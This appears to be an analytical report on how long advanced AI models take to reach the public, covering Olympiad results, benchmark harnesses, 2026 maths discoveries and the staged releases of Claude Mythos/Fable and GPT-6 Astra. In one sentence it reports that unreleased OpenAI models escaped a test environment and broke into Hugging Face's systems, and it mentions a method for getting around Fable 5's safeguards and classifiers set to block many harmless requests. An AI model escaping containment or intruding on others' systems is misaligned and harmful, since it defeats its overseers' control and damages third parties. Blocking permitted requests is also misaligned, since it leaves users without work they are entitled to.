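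OpenAI chose the goal, wrote the definition and took the measurements. It reported heavy use of agents, with 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but a researcher had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. That level of help is compatible with the word "intern", but an outside grader with a stricter definition could have reached a different verdict.

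### Incentives to announce early

Predicting an early date can attract investors, recruits and customers, and missing it has few consequences. At an investment conference, Musk described Grok 5 as the world's smartest AI "by a significant margin", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Critics have an audience too, and they can safely build a good forecasting record by listing things that will not change by December.

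Musk's dates were too early, but the record can't show why. People who plan large projects often underestimate how long they will take, even when they have nothing to gain, and the resulting delays look the same as those caused by deliberate hype. Some of Musk's statements fit badly with hype. At first he put the chance that Grok 5 would amount to artificial general intelligence at about 10%, and in November 2026 he said that Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Others fit it well. *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (凤凰网, 2026) reported that when Musk was asked in September how close Grok 4.8 was to general intelligence, he answered that Grok 5 would be it.

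Telling the two explanations apart would require the companies' internal schedules, which outsiders rarely see. If engineers expected to finish the following March while the chief executive was telling investors December, the public date was more than an honest mistake. Meta's large Behemoth model slipped from April 2025 to June and then to "fall or later", according to press reports that Fortune (2025) summarized, but Meta had never publicly committed to a date. A count of missed public deadlines would therefore omit Behemoth and make Meta look more punctual than a company that had announced the same schedule and missed it.

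## What unreleased models achieve before the public can use them

Outsiders rarely see a company's internal schedule, but companies sometimes announce what an unreleased model has done. Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad is a well-documented case. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced it within three days of each other in July 2025, and both commented on when the public might get something as good.

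### Olympiad gold

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42. Three former medallists marked each proof independently and had to agree on the score. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), Google DeepMind had entered the competition but OpenAI had not. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the Olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs as they would a student's but did not examine the model.

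Thirty-five points was also the lowest score that earned gold that year, so either model would have missed gold with one point fewer. Epoch AI considered the sixth problem very hard and the fourth and fifth straightforward, so a slightly different set of problems could have changed the result.

Models already available to the public did much worse. Gizmodo reported that none of the public models researchers tested scored more than 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly held contests, reported that the best public models scored slightly under 40%.

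OpenAI did not plan to release anything this good at mathematics "for several months", according to its announcement, which the programmer Willison reproduced on his blog. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the wait at "many months" in a post that a reader quoted on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Google DeepMind promised a version of its model first to trusted testers and then to subscribers of Google AI Ultra, its most expensive plan.

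On 1 August, subscribers got a faster variation of the model that had won gold. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* reports that this version reached bronze level in the company's own tests. The gold model took hours to work through a problem, and Google gave it only to a small group of mathematicians and academics. Willison (2025) recorded that a Google employee first announced that the gold model was available, then corrected the post. Anyone who used the uncorrected post to settle a forecasting question would have settled it incorrectly.

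DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone could download, was the first openly available model with a stated gold score. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that it had solved five of the 2025 problems. Willison (2025), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*, dates the download to 27 November, 131 days after OpenAI's announcement.

A closed model took longer. Google released Gemini 3 Deep Think to Ultra subscribers on 4 December 2025. *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app* (Doshi, 2025) described it as "building on" the gold-medal variants but gave no Olympiad score. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* claimed gold-level performance for an upgrade, which 9to5Google (2026) dates to 12 February 2026. Google's lag was therefore 206 days, or 136 if the December version already performed at that level.

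OpenAI's model was still not public when Neowin covered Google's December release, so its lag was at least 138 days. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek had promised a better version in the coming months and said that public releases now need a lot of polish, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*.

Two other systems could shorten the lag. On 28 July the start-up Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle, which writes proofs a computer can check, had reached gold level, and launched a test version of an iPhone app the same day (Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*). But a waiting list restricted access to the app, according to Harmonic's press release.

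*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes software that makes a model check and correct its own proofs. With this software, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already public, solved five of the six problems. Huang and Yang first posted the work in July 2025 and published their code.

| Date | System | Who could use it | Level on the 2025 problems | Days after 19 July 2025 |
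|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's software | anyone who ran the code and paid for the model | five of six solved | 12 at most |
| 28 July 2025 | Aristotle | people admitted from a waiting list | gold | 9 |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, full version | a small group of mathematicians and academics | gold | 13 |
| 1 August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, faster version | Ultra subscribers | bronze | 13 |
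| 27 November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 | anyone with enough hardware | gold | 131 |
| 4 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Ultra subscribers | not stated | 138 |
| 12 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, upgraded | Ultra subscribers | gold | 208 |

The lag is therefore under two weeks if added software counts for a question, a little over four months if an open-weight model counts, and almost seven months if only a finished product with a stated score counts. All three figures are measured from OpenAI's announcement, so they are probably too short.

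A year later, a publicly available model reached the milestone at low cost. Cline, a company that makes coding software, gave eight available models the 2026 IMO problems and had the proofs graded blind. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 30 points, one above that year's cut-off for gold. Its run cost 12 cents, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost about 140 times as much.

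### One model, several scores

Without the added software, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 31.6% on the same Olympiad, even after choosing the best of 32 attempts at each problem. Grok-4 had scored 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%, and both also solved five problems with the software. Huang and Yang explain that a model usually reaches its reasoning limit before it finishes an Olympiad proof. Their program has the model draft a proof, improve it, and report every error and gap. The model then revises the proof, and the program repeats the check and revision. It accepts a proof only after the proof passes the check five times. *MathArena* later tested the software with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

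DeepSeekMath-V2 also needed a lot of computation for its gold score. For each problem, it began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best, paired each with eight critiques, and wrote 512 revised proofs, repeating this process for up to 16 rounds. Someone who downloads the model and asks it for one proof can't expect the same result.

A larger difference appeared in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*), while the test's maintainers measured 62.7% in their standard setup (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Both scores are correct, but they come from different harnesses, the software that shows a game to the model and carries out its moves.

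The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so a bigger budget does not explain the higher score.

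OpenAI says that its two settings changes better match real use and do not target the test. ARC Prize thinks that a future general intelligence should manage with the standard harness, but it now publishes both scores. The 62.7% score is better for comparing companies, but 99.9% is probably closer to what the public can get out of a model, because paying developers can use these features too. A question about reaching "90% on ARC-AGI-3" could resolve either way if it doesn't name a harness.

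Safeguards can lower a public model's score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran the test without the public version's safeguards. At launch the public version refused to write even demonstration attacks, so an ordinary customer could not have reproduced the score.

### Mathematical results of 2026

By 2026 companies were also announcing solutions to open problems, some from internal models and others from models that anyone could use.

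OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum grew only slightly faster than n, at a rate of n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks towards zero as n increases. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for infinitely many values of n and a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI described the model as new, general-purpose and not built for mathematics, but did not give its name or a release date.

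Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture holds that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. The determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space around each point. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) traces the problem to 1939. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* dates the work to 19 July and names the AI model as Claude Fable 5.

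Fable 5 was open to the public at the time, and Anthropic had released it only a few weeks earlier, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. An outsider with a subscription could in principle have found the same map, although an Anthropic employee may have had a larger usage allowance or fewer restrictions. Checking the answer was quick. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof dated 20 July, and Terence Tao published an explanation the next day in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

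On 23 November the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links with the smallest total weight that connect every point in a network. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The model was very probably publicly available by then, because the testing firm Artificial Analysis published results for it that month in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and it was on sale in early December. But the researchers may have started work before the general release.

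According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. The model constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly.

| Result | Date in 2026 | Model | Open to the public at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
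| Unit distance conjecture disproved | 20 May | internal OpenAI model | no |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | 19 July | Claude Fable 5 | yes, for a few weeks |
| Minimum spanning tree algorithm | 23 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | very probably |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture disproved | 4 December | internal OpenAI model | no |

A fifth case would be hard to place in the table. OpenAI published two results on the gaps between prime numbers when it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. One shows that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart, down from the previous bound of 240. Astra had helped with this work before anyone outside OpenAI could buy it, but the apparent lag is only a few days because OpenAI announced the results and the model together.

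These four results were not chosen at random, so the even split between internal and public models is weak evidence of the true proportion. Still, access to a public model was sometimes enough for research of this kind. A release lag is harder to define for an open problem than for a contest. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so testers can check whether a later model reaches the old standard. Once an open problem is solved, no later model can be the first to solve it, and later models may have learned the published proof during training. For open problems, forecasters should ask who could use the model on the day of the result.

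### Release lags from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table below covers 15 leading models. Most of the dates come from two sets of Epoch AI data, which list when a developer announced a model and when each version became available. For Grok 3, Epoch gives the date programmers got access, 9 April 2025, but the public could use it from 19 February, according to Thompson's release history. "Not given" means the sources in the last column have no date.

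| Model | Training ended or internal use began | Announced | Restricted access | General availability | Days from announcement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | 14 Mar 2023 | not given | 14 Mar 2023 | 0 | Epoch AI; OpenAI for training |
| Claude 3 Opus | not given | 4 Mar 2024 | not given | 4 Mar 2024 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | early 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | not given | 20 Jun 2024 | 0 | Epoch AI; Amodei for training |
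| o1-preview | not given | 12 Sep 2024 | not given | 12 Sep 2024 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| o3 | not given | 20 Dec 2024 | not given | 16 Apr 2025 | 117 | Epoch AI |
| Grok 3 | not given | 17 Feb 2025 | not given | 19 Feb 2025 | 2 | Epoch AI; Thompson |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | not given | 20 May 2025 | trusted testers, no date | 1 Aug 2025 | 73 | Google |
| GPT-5 | not given | 7 Aug 2025 | not given | 7 Aug 2025 | 0 | Epoch AI |
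| Gemini 3 Pro | not given | 18 Nov 2025 | not given | 18 Nov 2025 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not given | 24 Nov 2025 | not given | 24 Nov 2025 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 | not given | 11 Dec 2025 | not given | 11 Dec 2025 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.5 | not given | 23 Apr 2026 | not given | 23 Apr 2026 | 0 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | not given | by 8 May 2026 | by 8 May 2026 | still restricted on 8 May 2026 | unknown | METR |
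| Claude Fable 5 | not given | not given | not given | a few weeks before 19 Jul 2026 | unknown | Monash Lens |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | Sep 2026 | same day | within days | a few | OpenAI |

Of the 13 models with a known interval between announcement and general availability, nine became available on the day they were announced, so the median interval is zero days. The longest is 117 days.

This median is a poor estimate of the release lag. Companies usually announce a product when it is ready to sell, so the time from announcement to release mostly reflects how they time their publicity. A model gains its abilities before the announcement, but laboratories seldom disclose when. GPT-4 finished its initial training in August 2022, about seven months before its release. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. That is about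 two to five months before release if he meant the June 2024 version, or six to nine if he meant the October 2024 update.

Even these figures only approximate the lag for a milestone, because a model may pass a test before its training ends or only after months of further work. The table also omits models that were never released, such as Meta's Behemoth and OpenAI's unit-distance model, because they have no interval to count.

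The lag between a result and public access is easier to see when a company announces the result before releasing the model. OpenAI announced o3's record score on the FrontierMath test 117 days before it released the model, and the public got a model capable of Olympiad gold, from DeepSeek, 131 days after the gold result. A forecaster who added the table's median lag of zero to the date of either result would have expected public access about four months too early.

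### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index to measure a related delay, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. It put the average lag at three months, or about seven points on the index, in data up to October 2025, and at four months, or eight points, since January 2026.

The lag for any one model is much less certain. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, which suggests a longer lag than average. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released three days later. Epoch also compares the eight-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months may therefore underestimate how far behind the best open-weight models are.

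The index also misses most unreleased models. Epoch lists a May 2026 Google DeepMind system for mathematicians as "unreleased" but gives it no score. If closed laboratories have stronger models that nobody outside can test, the average understates how far open-weight models are behind the best existing systems.

DeepSeek's open-weight model reached the public 77 days before the first closed product with a stated gold score at the Olympiad. It was therefore ahead among released systems, but 131 days behind OpenAI's unreleased model.

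METR estimated in March 2026 that the best internal models had 80% time horizons of three to four hours, compared with about an hour and a half for the best public ones. At a doubling time of 129 days, the internal models were roughly 129 to 183 days ahead, or four to six months. Adding Epoch's four months puts open-weight models eight to ten months behind the best internal ones. That total is approximate because it combines two different measures. Developers of open-weight models also have unreleased systems, so the gap between the laboratories themselves may be smaller.

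In August 2025 AI Frontiers argued that the gap between internal and public models could widen. A company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep that model from competitors, and some systems might never be released. The dates in the table are too incomplete to show whether companies are holding models back for longer.

But the capability gap can grow even if the delay stays the same. When that article appeared, the task lengths METR measured were doubling about every seven months, so a model held back for four months would be ahead by a factor of about 1.5. By November 2026 the doubling time was 3.6 months, and the same delay would put a model ahead by a factor of about 2.2.

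## How release decisions delay, speed up or reverse public access

Developers seldom explain the timing of a model's public release. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each held back a leading model because it was good at breaking into computer systems, and both published enough dates to show what took up much of the delay. In Anthropic's case, the US government also cut off access the public already had.

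### Claude Mythos from preview to public release

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company limited access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the aim was to let defenders repair their systems before models this capable became widespread.

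Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped to release models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, it opened Claude Fable 5 to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, called this the first widespread release of a model in this class. A forecaster who considered only the plan to withhold Mythos Preview would have expected a long wait.

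The true lag was longer than 63 days, because many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when it was announced on 7 April. If "several weeks" means three to five, the public got access 12 to 14 weeks after the first outside users, and even longer after the model first reached this level.

Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over for requests in certain areas of cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. It also set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). That setting probably brought the release forward,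 because a developer that can't yet tell harmful requests from similar harmless ones can block both and still release the model's other capabilities.

### The suspension of June 2026

The US government applied export controls to Fable 5 three days after its public release. The controls also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic had released to selected organisations on 9 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. It applied inside the United States too, including to Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The firm knew of no earlier case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model.

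Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Blocking access from foreign countries would not have been enough to comply, because an internet address can show roughly where a customer is, but not whether a customer in Ohio is a Canadian citizen. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

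The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models already on sale could do the same things. It also trained a new classifier to block the method, but this classifier flagged more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, perhaps because it accepted Anthropic's argument or because the new classifier satisfied it.

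| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the public use a Mythos-class model? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected organisations | no |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 | yes |
| 12 June | Export controls lead Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | no |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | no |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | no |
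| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | yes |

A forecasting question with a deadline of 30 June could have resolved either way, depending on its wording. "Will Anthropic release a Mythos-class model to the public by 30 June?" would resolve yes, but "Will the public be able to use one on 30 June?" would resolve no because access was suspended. The suspension does not change the 63-day lag before release, but someone who needed lasting access had to wait 85 days from the announcement.

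The suspension could also have changed who was able to make a discovery. Levent Alpöge posted the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 19 July, 18 days after public access to Fable 5 resumed. If the controls had lasted three weeks longer, that result would have come from a model closed to the public.

### What the public version lacks

Anthropic has continued to release the class in two versions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards and anyone can buy access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists results on 14 tests and gives a separate score for Mythos where Fable's safeguards interfere with the task. It gives only a Fable score on ten of the tests, including tests of programming, computer use and office work.

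| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research on a computer | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Hacking scenarios | not given | 76.3% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | not given | 89.6% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | not given | 85.1% |

The public therefore loses almost nothing on most of these tests. It probably loses a lot in cybersecurity and some biology, where Fable's safeguards block or limit the work, but the size of that loss is unknown because Anthropic gives no Fable scores for those three tests.

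Anthropic has expanded access to Mythos but still restricts it. The company added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries to the original partners, and in October it opened a programme that security teams can apply to join, with three levels of access.

Price does not explain the restriction. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40, about a third as much, but the public still can't buy it without passing the vetting.

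### GPT-6 Astra's delay and staged release

OpenAI first discussed the dangers of Astra almost a month before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had a "critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

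In July it emerged that other unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it secured its research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

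Holding back a finished model delays general availability but not the technical achievement, while pausing training delays the achievement and everything that follows. Some of the training that OpenAI held back was for future versions of Astra, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), so part of the delay will affect models that the public has not yet seen.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's own staff were using Astra. The company rolled it out internally "weeks before launch", as OpenAI told business customers in September.

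On 3 September, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its security programme, Daybreak. In its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI described the model that day as "not yet generally available" and promised broader access over the coming days. Around midday in California on 4 September, Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra was reaching Pro and Business subscribers, while those on the $20 Plus plan still had to wait.

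Altman soon announced that Astra was open to Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for long tasks and programming. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱”* (2026) reported the announcement on the morning of 5 September in China, when it was still 4 September in California. The best estimate for the date of general availability is therefore 4 September 2026, one day after restricted access began.

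Stricter question wording could give a later date. The rollout was gradual, and the first clear report of API access came on 7 September, in Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Plus subscribers could not choose Astra in the ordinary chat window. Free users got a different model, GPT-6 Luna, from 8 October, so a question that required free access to Astra would not have resolved yes in September.

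Astra became publicly available one day after its launch announcement and 28 days after OpenAI disclosed the test results on 7 August. Free Press Journal reported that safety work had delayed the release by several weeks, but outsiders can't calculate the exact delay without an original target date.

### Testing and building safeguards

Developers often give outside organisations time to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen collected the published testing times with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. The AI-assisted compilation may contain errors, but it quotes the developers' and testers' own reports for most entries.

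| Model | Released | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
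| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. None of these tests lasted that long. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 came closest. It lasted three weeks, and METR received a first version of the model four weeks before release.

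Tests this short can't account for the longest lags. METR's work on o3 took three weeks at most, less than a fifth of the 117 days between OpenAI's announcement of the model and its release. Testing can also run while a company prepares its servers and sets prices, so that it adds no delay. If testing was the last step before Opus 4.6's release, giving the UK institute 20 working days with the model instead of three would have postponed the release by about three and a half weeks.

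The list covers only models with published times, and companies may be less willing to publish very short ones. It also leaves out the work that follows when a test finds a problem. In both 2026 cases, building safeguards seems to have taken much longer than a typical outside test. OpenAI trained Astra to resist attempts to trick it into helping with hacking. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of these attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic needed up to nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview to prepare a version it was willing to sell.

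### Government review

Governments have so far tested models on much the same schedule as private evaluators. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about a week to test each of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. Reviews may become longer. After a presidential order on advanced AI dated 2 June 2026, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. OpenAI also planned to have government agencies test Astra. Neither company said how long these tests would take.

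The June suspension kept the model from the public for longer than a planned one-week review would have, and it was harder to forecast because it came without warning. Suspending a model is also more disruptive than reviewing it before release, because people have already built it into their work, whereas outsiders usually don't know the release date that a review would move.

### Computing capacity and price

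A company may finish a model but have too few chips to serve it to everyone. After GPT-5 launched in 2025, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had better models but could not offer them because "we don't have the capacity", BitDegree reported. An OpenAI spokesperson also cited capacity during Astra's staged release and called the model very large, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*.

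Companies can ration a model through high prices and tight limits instead of holding it back. These measures reduce how many people use the model, but they do not delay general availability. OpenAI limited subscribers on its $100 plan to 50 Astra messages a week in the chat window, and those on its $200 plan to 200 messages. Anthropic charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models. For the first week after Fable 5 returned in July, subscribers on several plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, but after that they had to buy credits.

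Safety measures also use computing capacity. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and evaluation required about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity. The company also monitors Astra in public use. If the ratio is similar there, a data centre that could otherwise serve 120 customers can serve only 100.

### Regional rules

There is little evidence that regional rules delay the models themselves. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on assistants that run on Astra, but left out Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It gave no reason, so this could reflect European law, a lack of support staff or caution. Pro subscribers in the same countries got another feature, Computer History, on 20 August, after users elsewhere. But the GPT-6 models that OpenAI added to the chat window in October began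 rolling out worldwide on the same day.

So far, region seems to have affected access to products built on a model more than access to the model itself. Region matters little when a question counts availability in any served country, but a question about users in Germany needs a separate estimate. The largest geographical restriction of 2026 came from the United States, and Anthropic's response also cut off access for Americans.

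### Rivals, revenue and shorter tests

Releases by rival companies often come close together. Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available on 1 September 2026, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, two days before OpenAI launched Astra. Meta and Google also updated their leading models that week, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* noted. The timing suggests that companies watch one another, although with so many releases, some would coincide by chance.

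OpenAI was under particular pressure. Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than rivals and open-weight developers. The dates in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) suggest that the slowdown was small. GPT-5.5 reached the API 50 days after GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 followed 76 days later. Astra became generally available 57 days after GPT-5.6, despite the safety delay. Customers waited no longer than usual for a new flagship model, though they might have had it sooner without the delay.

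OpenAI made the best-known promise to speed up releases in January 2025. On the 20th, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company would bring some releases forward, and on 31 January it released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. That date is not evidence that OpenAI sped up, because Altman had already written on 17 January that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks. OpenAI did not release the full o3 until April.

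Developers sometimes delay a release despite competition. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to do more safety testing, hours after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a strong one.

Revenue gives companies another reason to release quickly. A restricted model can earn money only from the organisations that have access, while OpenAI can sell a public one to its existing subscribers straight away. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in *The Work Now Within Reach* that new capabilities have "a direct route to customers" through products they already use.

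Those customers can also press for access. Pro subscribers, who were used to getting new models on launch day, complained when security customers received Astra first. Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout and said he hoped, but couldn't promise, that people could use the model over the weekend. Astra reached Plus subscribers on the Friday. OpenAI also gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limits for each day they had to wait, so a longer delay meant giving away more usage. The complaints may have brought access forward by a day or two, but they came too late to affect the weeks of safety work.

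A company can also release a model without waiting for every test to finish. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive people, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the model's release. Apollo decided against giving a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken significant time, and Anthropic released the model on schedule.

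The published testing times cover too few models, and the models differ too much, to establish whether testing is getting shorter. METR's evaluations of OpenAI models lasted six days in 2024, three weeks for GPT-5 and two weeks after that. The UK institute had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6.

### Whether restricted release is becoming normal

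One view is that competition will keep release lags short. Most of the leading models released since 2023 became available the day they were announced, and the two that worried their developers most in 2026 were held back only briefly. Anthropic went from having no plan to release Mythos Preview to selling a model of the same class in 63 days. OpenAI gave security customers a one-day head start. A company that holds a model back for much longer risks losing customers to a rival that has released something as good.

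The opposing view is that models are becoming dangerous enough to make restricted release normal. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026), published the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, agreed with the decision to limit access. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested Astra might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared Astra's release with that of Mythos. OpenAI released its first model with a "high" hacking rating in February 2026 and its first "critical" one only seven months later, so more decisions to delay or restrict access are likely.

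Each view is right about different abilities. For programming, mathematics and office work, the cases favour the competition view. The restricted stage may also have been a result of being first, since Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same day. Selected organisations had a nine-week head start with the general abilities of the first Mythos model, but no head start with those of the next.

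Restrictions on access to hacking and some biology capabilities have lasted. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 were all released only to vetted users. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them only to approved defenders. Both companies now run standing programmes through which security teams can apply for access, which suggests they expect the restrictions to continue.

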